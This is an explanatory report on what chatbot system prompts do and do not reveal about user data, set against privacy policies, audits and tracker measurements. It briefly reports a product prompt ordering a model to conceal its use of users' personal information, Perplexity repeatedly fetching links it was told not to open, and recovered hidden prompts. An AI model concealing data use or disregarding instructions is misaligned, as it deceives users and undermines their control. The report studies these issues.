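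AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) puts a collected copy of Claude Fable 5's prompt at around 25,000 words, though it advises some caution about collected copies. It attributes much of the growth in prompt length to tool instructions. It also reports that xAI and Alibaba keep their prompts short, with fewer tools, so a published Grok prompt might omit less simply because the full prompt is shorter.

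Even good copies of a prompt often differ. Lin and colleagues found a second copy for 50 of their 88 prompts. Only 22 of these pairs overlapped by more than 70 per cent, and eight were nearly identical. In some pairs one copy omits the tools, and in a few the nearest match came from a different generation of the model. But some differences exist because the product itself varies. Two copies of the GPT-5 prompt overlapped by only 26 per cent, because they came from different dates and had different tools switched on. A popular chatbot therefore has many deployed prompts that share some passages, rather than a single prompt that its maker could publish.

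Anthropic now states on the page introducing its prompts that the published version applies only in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use versions it does not publish. It did not mention these other versions in an earlier edition of the page. Anthropic doesn't say how the versions differ, or what share of chats uses the published one. A user who gets a strange answer with web search on can read the published prompt for clues, but she can't assume that the model received those words.

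Anthropic could also move a rule from the published version into an unpublished one, and the rule would seem to have disappeared. Something similar probably happened to the instructions for ending abusive conversations. Claude told Willison that several blocks of text follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on, including notes on memory, tools for past chats, rules for web search and citations, and instructions for creating files. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but this answer fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions and how Anthropic's software joins tool definitions to a developer's prompt.

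### Placeholders and switches

Template variables are a smaller gap. Near the end of the published prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model to answer as a well-informed person in June 2026 would if talking to someone from a later date. The published text shows that later date as a placeholder, currentDateTime, which the software fills in for each chat. According to Willison, the placeholder occurs nowhere else in the prompt, and readers lose almost nothing by seeing it unfilled.

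Other placeholders matter more because they hold facts about the user. In a security analysis that Willison discussed in December 2024, Johann Rehberger found that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location. Publishing a template like this would show which kinds of facts the company gives the model, but a user would need to see her own filled-in copy to check whether the model had her correct location.

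xAI's files also contain switches, which include or remove a passage according to the user's settings. In the Grok 3 file, as *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* reproduces it, a line about searching the web and X appears unless search is disabled, and a passage about memory appears only if memory is enabled. The file therefore contains the text for every combination of these settings, although it can't show which combination a particular user has. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes the text for one combination and withholds the rest. In this respect xAI's neglected repository had the better design, and Anthropic could adopt it without publishing a separate page for every version.

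### Hidden text in the API

Developers who use a model through an API don't always write the whole prompt, though they might expect to. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying a system prompt, and it correctly answered 15 August 2025. A model can't learn today's date from its training, so some other text must have supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

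Tommy Hughes recovered what may be the hidden text. It includes the date, a note that the model is being accessed through an API and that software may have to process its output, and a default wordiness of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. The model should override this default if a developer or user asks for a different length. Willison couldn't confirm the text, but suspected that it was accurate because a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT. When he asked GPT-5 about its wordiness, it also gave a setting of about 3. He wanted OpenAI to document the prompt officially, and wrote that he would be much more comfortable with it if he knew exactly what was in it.

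Even instructions that seem harmless, like the ones OpenAI adds to GPT-5, can mislead researchers. A researcher who measured how concise GPT-5 is, without adding a prompt of her own, would partly be measuring the effect of OpenAI's instruction. A business that builds a chatbot on GPT-5 also couldn't fully disclose the chatbot's instructions. It could publish its own prompt, but it has never seen the part that OpenAI adds.

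Here xAI was again more open than its competitors, at least in 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's repository included the text that the company inserts before requests to Grok models through the API. Anthropic documents the text that its software adds to API requests when a developer supplies tools. Beyond that, it says only that updates to its published prompts do not apply to its API, which does not rule out other added text.

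## What do instructions reveal about user data?

Even a prompt with large gaps can contain facts about user data that a user would be unlikely to discover by chatting. A model usually needs some instruction to operate a feature, so if a chatbot can save memories or look up locations, its prompt tends to contain some evidence of this.

### Memory, location and browsing history

xAI is fairly frank about memory in the Grok 3 prompt it published in May 2025. When the feature is on, xAI tells the model to assume that memory will include every chat. It also tells the model never to confirm that it has changed or forgotten a memory, or that it won't save one. This is probably because the model can't do any of these things, so a confirmation would be false, rather than because xAI wants secrecy. To change what Grok remembers, users have to pick the chat from a menu or turn memory off in their settings.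 Readers of the prompt learn that Grok saves chats by default while memory is on, and that they shouldn't rely on its claims to have forgotten something.

Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 contained a similar clue about location. According to Willison, Anthropic told Claude to use its tools to fill in missing details before asking the user, such as by looking up the user's location or checking a calendar. A user who asks for a nearby pharmacy might expect Claude to ask where she is. She would learn from this line that Claude may look up her location instead, but not whether the app asks her permission first. The published prompt for Opus 5, from November, has no such instruction and doesn't mention location or calendars. Anthropic may have dropped the instruction or moved it into text that it doesn't publish.

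Prompts written only to process personal data can be especially informative. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, includes in its public source code a prompt for extracting memories from a user's browser data. The prompt defines a memory as a short statement about the user's interests or behaviour, such as products and brands, that can help personalise their experience. Readers therefore learn where the data comes from, what the software makes from it, and why. Mozilla also instructs the model to exclude medical, financial, political, religious and other sensitive activities, but this restricts only the memories the model writes. Unless other code filters the browsing data first, the model still receives sensitive records, such as a visit to a fertility clinic's website.

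A few instructions reveal things the company would probably have preferred to keep quiet. Lin and colleagues quote one, from a product they don't name, that requires the model to "never share that a user's information is being accessed and used" and to work the information into its answers subtly, without explanation. A user could hardly learn this from the chatbot, so here the prompt is much better evidence than the product itself.

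Claude has a milder rule, if a collected copy of the full Claude Fable 5 prompt is accurate. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* reports that its memory section bars phrases such as "based on your data", so that Claude seems like a colleague who remembers rather than a system reading a file. The rule concerns style, and Claude could presumably still explain where it got a fact if the user asked. But without such phrases, a user might not notice that an answer draws on her old chats. The same section turns memory off in incognito chats and gives Claude a tool for editing its saved memories. Anthropic apparently omits memory notes, among other blocks, from its published prompts, so readers of the official text would miss what may be the most useful passage about their data.

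### The Claude Opus 5 prompt, line by line

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that gives the prompt in English, includes a version dated 9 November 2026. This version is a good test of what a reader can learn because it is official, recent and several thousand words long, though it applies only to some chats. Most of it covers tone, dangerous requests, mental health and politics, and the lines about user data are scattered among these subjects.

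The table sorts eight of them. The second column lists what a user can be sure of if the prompt is accurate. A classifier (third row) is a program that sorts text into categories, such as harmless and suspicious.

| What the prompt mentions | What she learns for certain | What she can infer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings for searching past chats and generating memory from them | Claude can draw on earlier chats, and she can switch this off | Anthropic stores chats in a form that software can search | Whether the settings are on at first, and what happens to existing memories when she switches them off |
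| A thumbs-down button for feedback to Anthropic | Pressing it sends feedback to the company | Part of the chat probably goes too, since a bare vote would be of little use | How much of the chat goes, who reads it and how long Anthropic keeps it |
| Reminders that Anthropic sends Claude when a classifier fires | Software other than Claude checks chats, and Anthropic can add text to her messages | The checks cover images and hacking, among other subjects | Whether Anthropic links an alert to her account or shows the chat to staff |
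| Redirection of some queries from Claude Fable to Opus 5 | The model that answers may not be the one she chose | Software examines the subject of every query to Fable | Whether Anthropic keeps a record of redirected queries |
| A more careful manner with suspected minors | Claude may act on a suspicion that she is under 18 | It goes mainly by what she writes | Whether the suspicion leaves any record outside the chat |
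| The dose of a medicine for a child | Claude asks for the child's age and weight if she has given neither | Her answer becomes part of the stored chat | Whether the memory software saves it |
| Help with deciding how to vote | Claude may use her views and priorities to organise the information | With memory on, it could use views from earlier chats | Whether the memory software saves political opinions |
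| A placeholder for the date and time | Software adds the date and time to the prompt | If this is her local time, it narrows down where she is | Whether it is her local time or the server's |

The lines about medicine and voting are easy to overlook because neither is written as a statement about data. Anthropic has a good reason to make Claude ask for a child's weight, since a small dosing error can seriously harm an infant. But the instruction also leads a parent to type someone else's health details into a chat that the company may store. Similarly, anyone who wants help with a ballot has an incentive to describe their politics. A prompt can therefore increase the personal data a company receives without telling the model to collect it.

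Another clue is in the rules on weapons, where Anthropic tells Claude to stop helping with a weapon design "even if a prior-session summary shows Claude already helping". So Claude sometimes receives a summary of an earlier session, which a program or another model must have written. A user who looked only at the list of settings would miss this. It isn't clear whether these summaries are the same as the memories she can switch off.

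Some inferences are riskier, particularly those from labels. One of the reminders, "ip_reminder", very probably concerns intellectual property, but a worried user could think it refers to her IP address, which identifies her internet connection.

Anthropic mentions confidentiality in the prompt only in relation to crisis helplines. It tells Claude not to promise that a helpline is confidential or won't involve the authorities, because this varies. A distressed user might well want to know whether her chat with Claude is confidential or could involve the authorities, but the prompt doesn't include that information.

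If she asked Claude directly, it would probably say that it didn't know and refer her to the support website. Anthropic instructs it to do this for product or account questions, including "anything related to Claude or Anthropic". The same instruction was in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*. This is sensible because a confident but wrong answer about data retention could do more harm than no answer. It also means that, by Anthropic's own design, the chatbot and its prompt are the wrong place to look for the company's data practices.

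### The audit of 88 products

Anthropic's prompts are unusually long and careful, so they may not be typical. In an audit published in July 2026, Lin and colleagues checked 88 commercial AI products for instructions that protect or harm users. The products were 37 general chatbots, 25 coding assistants, 9 autonomous agents, 5 search and research tools and 12 specialised applications.

The auditors scored instructions on eight dimensions: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for the user's choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. They linked each dimension to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Privacy, for example, corresponds partly to Article 12, which protects private life and correspondence. An instruction counts as protecting privacy if it discourages needless collection, retention or disclosure of personal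 data, or makes the use of data clearer. An instruction to tell users that others will be able to see the data they share would qualify.

The review took three rounds. First, the model Claude Opus 4.6 read each prompt once for every dimension and marked passages that might be relevant. The auditors told it to include doubtful cases because people would check them later. Six trained annotators then rejected weak proposals and added passages the model had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed the remaining passages and kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed. In an earlier trial on 20 passages, the annotators' agreement score was 0.933, where 1 is complete agreement.

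All but one of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction. Only about 60 per cent had one on privacy, compared with more than 90 per cent for truthfulness and for respect for the user's choices. So roughly 35 products had no instruction that the auditors considered protective of privacy. Instructions that harm privacy, such as the order to hide the use of personal information, were much rarer. The second most common kind of problem, which concerned truthfulness, affected 14.8 per cent of products, so at most 13 products had a problematic privacy instruction.

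The 60 per cent figure is easy to misread because the auditors did not score instructions that define a product's core functions. Their example is "Use the add_memory tool to store user preferences". Removing this line would break the product's memory, so they treat it as a design decision. If the company added a clause against storing sensitive information, they would count it as protective. This is reasonable in a study of whether companies protect users, but it leaves out the lines from which a user could learn what the product saves. A product that stores every preference could score zero on privacy, and so could a product with no memory, which might have little need for a privacy instruction.

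Some of the protective instructions may also have little to do with personal chats, such as one about a pregnancy test. The most frequent terms in the privacy passages include "data", "sensitive" and "secret". Programmers use "secret" for passwords and access keys, and more than a quarter of the products are coding assistants, so some of these instructions probably tell the model to keep passwords out of code.

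Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain their leaked or disclosed copies match the deployed versions, and that products with easily extracted prompts may be over-represented. Missing tool descriptions could matter even more for privacy. For Claude Opus 4.6, the auditors used the shorter of two known copies, which lacks the full tool schemas. A company that wanted to keep sensitive facts out of memory might well put the rule in the memory tool's description, where this audit would not have found it. The true share of products with a protective instruction could therefore be higher than 60 per cent.

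The paper also gives inconsistent totals for the number of instructions. The abstract refers to 3,249 instructions, but the results report 2,420 entries from 1,818 distinct passages, with a passage counted twice if it is relevant to two dimensions. Adding the 44 entries that the auditors set aside as borderline doesn't close the gap. The larger number may include proposals that the human reviewers rejected, but the paper doesn't explain it. The discrepancy barely affects the privacy finding, because the percentages of products don't depend on this total. The safer figure for the number of instructions is 2,420, because the paper breaks it down into 2,346 protective entries and 74 problematic ones.

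### The subjects of 1,309 prompts

Neumann and colleagues sorted a much larger collection, of 1,309 prompts, by subject. They gathered the prompts in July 2025, taking 32 from official sources such as Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft and the rest from popular GitHub collections. About 85 per cent belong to single-purpose chatbots, such as one that teaches German to beginners. The collection is therefore a better guide to what people write in prompts generally than to the products with the most users.

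The researchers began by reading 41 prompts line by line, most of them official, and grouped the instructions into seven themes. They then used LLooM, a program that has language models propose themes in large bodies of text, to analyse the whole collection. It produced 240 concepts, which the researchers grouped into seven final topics:

- the AI's role and identity
- its capabilities and areas of expertise
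- communication style
- compliance, safety and security
- deployment and operation
- values and principles
- the quality of responses

The classification puts privacy handling under values and principles, next to objectivity and cultural considerations, so it treats privacy as a matter of how the AI should behave. No topic covers what data the company collects, how long it keeps the data or who receives it. The closest is deployment and operation, which covers the tools a model can use and would presumably include an instruction to save memories or look up a location. This topic appeared in over 40 per cent of the prompts for multi-purpose products, but only a little over 20 per cent of those for single-purpose chatbots.

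Some of the prompts may well mention a data practice, since seven broad topics can't capture every rare remark. Before the computer analysis, the researchers also removed web addresses, which could have included links to privacy policies, and personal information such as a username and a note that the user was based in San Francisco. This was reasonable in a study of topics, but it discarded possible evidence that software had put a user's name and city into the prompt. Still, the researchers first read the original texts, and no theme about company data practices emerged from that reading either. If such statements were common in official prompts, people reading line by line would probably have noticed them.

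### What a privacy instruction controls

A company's instruction to protect privacy can stop its model from repeating a user's health problem in an unrelated answer, saving it as a memory, or including it in a web search. These protections matter, especially in products that act on a user's behalf, but they are not perfectly reliable because models sometimes disregard instructions.

An instruction to a model has no effect on software that handles a user's messages without using the model. Lin and colleagues give "never store private or sensitive information in memory" as an example of a safeguard. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot with this instruction that she is trying for a baby. If the model follows the instruction, it creates no memory of this. But the chat may remain on the company's servers, and if the product also lets the model search past chats, the model could find her message a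 month later.

The folder uploads by xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, revealed a much larger gap of this kind. In *13 posts tagged “xai”*, Willison relays one user's report that the uploads included SSH keys (files that give access to other computers), a password database, documents and photos. In the code that xAI then released, Willison found the remains of the upload software in files separate from the prompts. An instruction to respect the user's privacy would almost certainly not have stopped the upload. xAI stopped it by changing the software, so that one of the upload functions now returns an error. The company also turned off default retention and promised to delete the data it already had, neither of which it could have done by editing a prompt.

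### Asking the chatbot

Users who don't want to read a chatbot's instructions can ask it what information it has about them. The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026), a column by Brian X. Chen, encourages this and warns that Gemini's and ChatGPT's inferences about users can be unsettling. The exercise can be worthwhile, but the answers are weak evidence about a company's data practices.

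A model's answers about user data are unreliable mainly because it can report only on the text it receives, which normally doesn't include server logs, reviewers' copies or the information that trackers have sent to advertisers. The answer "I know nothing about you" may correctly describe the model's input even if the company holds years of chats. The company may also have instructed the model to say that it doesn't know, or to conceal its use of personal information, as in the instruction that Lin and colleagues found.

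A positive answer is more informative. If the chatbot mentions that a user is trying for a baby, and she hasn't said so in this chat, the fact very likely came from a stored chat or a memory. She still needs some caution, because a model might guess her age or occupation from the way she writes and present the guess as something it knew. A specific detail that she remembers typing months ago is much better evidence of stored data than a plausible description of her personality.

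Questions about policy are harder still for a chatbot. While discussing the Claude 4 prompt, Willison called asking models about themselves "mostly a bad idea". He explains in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that a model's training data is older than the latest version of the product it runs in. In October 2025 he praised one exception, Claude Code, whose prompt tells the model to fetch Anthropic's current documentation when a user asks about the tool. He wanted ChatGPT and the ordinary Claude app to do the same. With a similar instruction for privacy questions, a chatbot could at least repeat the company's current statement on data retention, but it still couldn't check whether the servers delete anything.

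## What do instructions leave out about user data?

If a chatbot refers a user to the support website, she will probably end up at the company's privacy policy. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six American developers for their Stanford University study, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The study covers most of what someone who reads only the prompt would miss, and it also documents how much the policies themselves leave out.

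The researchers started from each company's main policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents about the chatbot. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected whatever the company linked to during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They found 28 documents in total, six of them from OpenAI.

The team then sorted the text with a coding scheme, a set of categories that readers apply to every document. Most of the categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which requires companies to disclose what kinds of personal information they collect, where they get it, why they collect or share it, and who receives it. The team took a few more from European law and created others for practices that neither law describes, such as training on chats. Team members coded the text by hand because they considered language models too unreliable, and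 a second member checked each person's work.

This method shows what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Companies also revise their policies often, so some details from 2025 have probably changed.

### Collection

A model needs only a fraction of the data that a company collects, so the company has little reason to mention the rest in a prompt. For example, a user could infer from Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 that Claude might look up her location. A month later, researchers at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, tested Claude's Android app. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the app was also sending location coordinates and the phone's device ID to Sift Science, a fraud-detection service. Preventing fraud is an ordinary reason to collect such data, but the model plays no part in it, and the user could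 not have guessed from the prompt that the app was sending this data.

Some training data comes from a company's other products. King and colleagues quote Microsoft as saying it trains AI on data from Bing, MSN, Copilot and people's interactions with ads. Meta wrote that it uses posts, photos and captions, but not private messages.

Companies can also collect data about users outside the chatbot. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) describes an OpenAI advertising cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a browser. When someone visits an advertiser's website, her browser can send the cookie along with data about what she does there. OpenAI appears to have designed the cookie to link this activity to her ChatGPT account. The link is an inference from the design, because the investigation did not observe the match,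 which would take place on OpenAI's servers.

It is hard to establish even what companies do with uploaded files. King and colleagues include Google in their text among the companies that may train on users' images, but they indicate in their table of data sources that it does not. They say they found it challenging to work across so many documents, and an ordinary user would presumably find it harder.

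### Training on chats

King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its privacy policies don't mention AI training, and the summary table lists the practice as "not specified". The researchers relied instead on a notice in the chat window of Nova, Amazon's chatbot, which tells users that the company may review and keep their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". This is fairly good evidence, but even a careful reader of the policies would have missed it.

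Several of the other companies wrote that they "may" or "could" train on chats. King and colleagues treat this wording as an admission that a company does so, unless the company rules the practice out. That is a sensible reading, since the company has reserved the right, but it doesn't show that any particular chat was used for training.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI let users opt out of having their chats used for training. The researchers found no clear way to opt out at Meta, and their text and summary table are inconsistent about Google. Business customers generally don't have to opt out, because companies exclude their chats from training unless the customers agree to it. If two people asked the same model the same question, one from a business account and one from a personal account, only the personal chat would be used for training by default. The company wouldn't need to give the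 model different instructions for the two accounts.

Default settings matter because most people don't change them. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues describe as an attempt to make users feel guilty about opting out.

The policies also differ on what companies remove from chats before training. Only Microsoft said that it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data. Anthropic wrote that it trains its models not to disclose or repeat personal data they may have picked up in training. This restricts the models' output, not their training data, so a model that never repeats a user's medical history may still have learned from it, and the company may still have the chat.

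A year later, in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), King said that outsiders still don't really know what data companies remove or how they clean it, and that there is "very little transparency" about the process.

### Retention

According to the text of the Stanford paper, all six companies appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Its summary table lists indefinite retention only for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Both could be correct if the table covers only ordinary chats and the text also counts exceptions, such as chats that a company has flagged.

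Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and users could change this to three or 36 months. But if a human reviewer had seen a chat, Google kept that copy for three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user had chosen three months. Temporary chats had shorter limits of three days at Google and 30 days at OpenAI.

Meta gave no retention period. It wrote that it keeps information for as long as it needs to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests. A user can't work out from this when her data will be deleted, so on this question the policy is hardly more useful to her than a system prompt.

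### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic, which was already publishing its prompts, announced a change to its data practices. Under its earlier policy, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had "explicitly opted in". From September it trained on them unless the user opted out. Under the new rules, it kept data for 30 days if the user opted out and for five years otherwise.

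The main text of the Stanford paper clearly describes the switch as a move from opt-in to opt-out, and IAPP agrees, calling Anthropic the last holdout among the major providers. A footnote in the paper mistakenly reverses the direction.

A user who relied on the prompts Anthropic published in those months would very probably not have learned of the change. Anthropic trains on chats and deletes them only after the model has answered, so the new terms didn't require Claude to behave differently. Claude could have answered a question about pregnancy tests the same way in August and October, even though Anthropic would keep the October chat for years and train on it.

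Anthropic may still have added a line to some prompts from that period telling Claude how to explain the new terms. But that line would have had limited value, because the rules now differed from user to user. A prompt shared by all users could list both retention periods, but users would have had to check their own settings to learn which one applied to them.

Anthropic's later prompts also make such a line seem unlikely, because they refer these questions to the support website. The Opus 5 prompt of November 2026, more than a year after the change, still contained nothing about how long Anthropic keeps chats.

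### Human review

Companies also have people read users' chats to help train their models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts, which could include sensitive personal information. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies, partly to train it to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

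OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before the prompts reach reviewers, but acknowledged sensitive details can still get through. The contractors do not see usernames. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

King and colleagues had already found that Google and OpenAI both disclosed human review for training and warned users against entering personal information they wouldn't want others to see. Cox's report adds the scale of the work and a much better idea of what reviewers see. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't know: "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. This is one person's impression, but it is easy to believe, since the warnings were in documents that users have to go and find.

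Removing usernames also gives users only limited protection. King and colleagues cite a 2025 Business Insider investigation of Meta, in which contractors said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from chats the contractors shared with them.

A company could easily include the aims of this work in a published prompt, for example by telling the model not to flatter people or pretend to be human. Readers would learn how the company wants its chatbot to behave, but not that strangers were reading users' conversations to make it behave that way.

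### Children's chats

King and colleagues found that four of the six developers appear to train on children's chats: Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Google wrote that it trains on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not explain how they treat teenagers' chats. The researchers inferred that the three companies probably train on these chats by default, because they accept users from the age of 13 and mention no exception.

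Even the age limit is uncertain for Amazon, because the paper's text says that Amazon accepts teenagers and its summary table says that it does not. The evidence supports the finding reasonably well for Meta and OpenAI, and for Google when the teenager agrees, but only weakly for Amazon.

The other two companies had clearer rules, with some gaps. Microsoft said it does not train Copilot on data from logged-in users under 18, but that promise would not cover a teenager who chats without logging in. Anthropic accepted nobody under 18 but did not require people to verify their age, so it could have received chats from teenagers who lied.

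Prompts can include rules about minors, as the one for Claude Opus 5 does. Such a rule may well protect a teenager during the conversation, but her parents can't tell from it whether Anthropic keeps the chat or removes it from its training data.

### Chat titles, links and trackers

Outsiders have the best evidence on sharing, because they can record data as it leaves a browser or phone. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and Mistral's Le Chat. The team, mostly from IMDEA Networks, ran the tests in Spain in May 2026 and completed the paper in September.

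In the tests described in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026), researchers asked health questions as a user with a medical condition might. They recorded the resulting traffic in Chrome and on an Android phone, and inspected the apps' code. They repeated the test with different cookie banner choices (ignoring it, rejecting non-essential cookies and accepting everything), with guest, free and paid accounts, and with shared and unshared chats. They ran each combination once because pilot runs had given the same result every time.

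All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. The researchers counted 44 outside organisations, 34 of them in advertising or tracking. This count includes some companies' own products, so if Gemini sent data to Google's advertising service, that counted as sharing with a third party. Jazlan and colleagues, who tested 20 chatbots in April, did not count such transfers and concluded that Gemini contacted no third parties. The difference in definition matters because a user may not mind Google sending data to itself.

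Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps sent trackers data derived from the conversation. Contact with a tracker without such data can be fairly harmless, for instance if a company only wants to know that its page loaded. The table lists what trackers received from the six websites, based on the accounts by Cornelißen, by Zahn, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, and by the French privacy blog MacSouverain, in *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026).

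| Service | What trackers received |
|---|---|
| Grok | Links to chats and their titles, sent to Meta, TikTok and others. For shared chats, also the user's latest message and an image of the chat |
| Gemini | Chat titles |
| Le Chat | Links, titles and the user's email address, sent to Intercom, which provides customer-support windows |
| Claude | The chat's ID, sent to Datadog, which monitors software performance, and the link and email address, sent to Intercom |
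| ChatGPT | The chat's ID, sent to Datadog |
| Perplexity | Links and the email address, sent to Datadog |

Perplexity's Android app also sent the text that users typed to Wingify, a company that helps others test versions of their products.

A chat's title can be nearly as revealing as the user's question. When the researchers asked Grok about the first signs of Parkinson's disease, it named the chat "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms". A link reveals much more if anyone who has it can open the chat, which was the default on Grok. The researchers planted test links inside Grok conversations and recorded 70 visits from 14 countries. But they have no evidence that the advertising companies read anyone's chats.

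The blogger ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, criticised an earlier version of this research for dramatic framing, arguing that only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity leaked links that could give a tracker access to the conversation. This is a fair objection to treating every leaked link as a leaked chat, since Claude and ChatGPT let only the owner open an unshared chat. It is less convincing for chat titles, which a tracker can read without opening the chat.

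### What refusing cookies changed

The effect of refusing cookies varied greatly between services. Cornelißen reports that trackers at four of the nine services kept collecting data after users refused. Paying for an account made no clear difference. Rijo reports that 80.8 per cent of third-party services stayed active, but this figure overstates the risk to conversations, because an active service doesn't necessarily receive anything from the chat.

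According to MacSouverain, refusing stopped all of this traffic for a user's own chats on Grok's website. On Perplexity, Datadog still received the links and email address. Le Chat offered no way to refuse. On Claude, refusing stopped Datadog and the advertising trackers, but Anthropic classed Intercom as "necessary", so Intercom received the link and email address either way.

In May 2026, the IMDEA team published LeakyLM, a web page with preliminary results for four services. LeakyLM reports that if a user accepted all cookies on Claude, her browser could send a record of her activity to an address that belongs to Anthropic. Anthropic's servers would then forward it to up to eleven advertising and analytics services, including Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google. An ad blocker can't stop the forwarding because it happens outside the browser. The researchers couldn't observe it directly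 for the same reason, so they inferred it from a configuration file, in which Anthropic had allowed the email address and country to go to Facebook and blocked the title of the chat.

The preliminary results differ from the later ones in two places. In May the team reported that ChatGPT sent titles to Google Analytics for logged-in free users, whatever their cookie choices, but accounts of the September paper do not include ChatGPT among the services that sent titles. The team also reported in May that Google Analytics ran on Grok even after users refused cookies. The companies may have changed their software between the two rounds of tests, or the test conditions may have differed. Measurements like these can go out of date within weeks.

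Private chats may offer better protection than the cookie banner. Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test in the private mode of seven chatbots and found that no conversation or identity data reached a third party. But the IMDEA team warned on LeakyLM that private mode does not prevent the exposure they found. The seven chatbots include all four that LeakyLM covers, so the choice of services doesn't explain the disagreement. Jazlan and colleagues used only one prompt and excluded traffic from before the private session began, so private mode may not stop every leak. Companies also describe these modes mainly in terms of retention, training and personalisation, and don't promise that they block trackers.

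### What companies disclosed about sharing

Privacy policies are a better source on user data than prompts, but they are often too vague to be much use. Jazlan and colleagues compared the traffic they recorded with the policies of all 20 chatbots. Every company disclosed some general purposes for collecting data, such as analytics or advertising, but eight did not name the recipients the researchers observed. Anthropic and OpenRouter did much better, naming many of the third parties on their sites and describing the data those parties receive.

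A partial list of who receives user data can be more misleading than no list. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark each named some third parties but left out Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what appears on a page so that the site's owner can replay it. All three sent Clarity the text of the conversation, including "pregnancy test near me" and part of the answer. A user who checked the list might reasonably have concluded that Microsoft was not involved.

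When Genspark displayed a map of places near the user, it also sent her full question to Google by putting it in the web address of a Google Maps window. Jazlan and colleagues suggest that Genspark could have worked out the location on its own servers and sent Google only the coordinates.

Some companies may not know what they are sharing. Bekos and colleagues found that many leaks are unintentional and happen because trackers routinely collect page titles. Even an honest company can't disclose a leak in its prompt or policy if it hasn't noticed the leak.

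The companies' responses to the IMDEA findings were limited. The researchers informed xAI on 17 April 2026 and had received no reply when they completed the paper. On 10 September, Grok's links were still public by default. OpenAI added a note about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, but the researchers leave open whether their work influenced the change. Perplexity had stopped sending chat links to Meta on 3 April, possibly because of a lawsuit filed three days earlier.

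A test of Perplexity also suggests that an instruction may not control what a chatbot does. The researchers placed test links in conversations and told the chatbot not to open them, but according to Cornelißen, it repeatedly fetched them anyway. It isn't clear whether the model failed to follow the instruction or other software opened the links without the model's involvement.

### Six questions and three sources

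Traffic tests can follow data only as far as a company's servers. Training, deletion and human review happen after that point, so users depend on the company's statements or on insiders who talk to journalists. The table lists the most a user can usually expect from each source.

| Question | System prompt | Privacy policy | Outside measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the company collect? | Data that the model uses, such as memories or a location | Broad categories, often spread over several documents | Whatever leaves the browser or phone during a test, including device IDs |
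| Does it train on chats? | Usually nothing | The default and any opt-out, though Amazon stated this only in its chat window | Nothing, because training happens on the company's servers |
| How long does it keep chats? | Usually nothing, though it may explain how to remove a memory | Periods for some chats, with open-ended exceptions | Nothing direct |
| Do people read them? | At most a hint, such as a feedback button | At Google and OpenAI, that reviewers may read chats | Nothing from traffic, though leaks have revealed some details at OpenAI |
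| Who else receives data? | Some of the tools that the model can call | Types of recipient and sometimes their names | Names of recipients and often what they received, except for data that servers forward |
| Does it treat children's chats differently? | How the model should answer a suspected minor | Clear rules at Microsoft and Google, but none that explain training at Meta or OpenAI | Nothing about training |

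## What does the law require companies to disclose about instructions and about data?

Companies write privacy policies largely because the law requires them to, but as of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States appears to require a company to publish a consumer chatbot's system prompt. The rules that do mention system prompts cover disclosure to a purchasing agency or a regulator, and they have little to do with users' privacy.

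### Prompts in American federal purchasing

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, concerns accuracy. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily access them.

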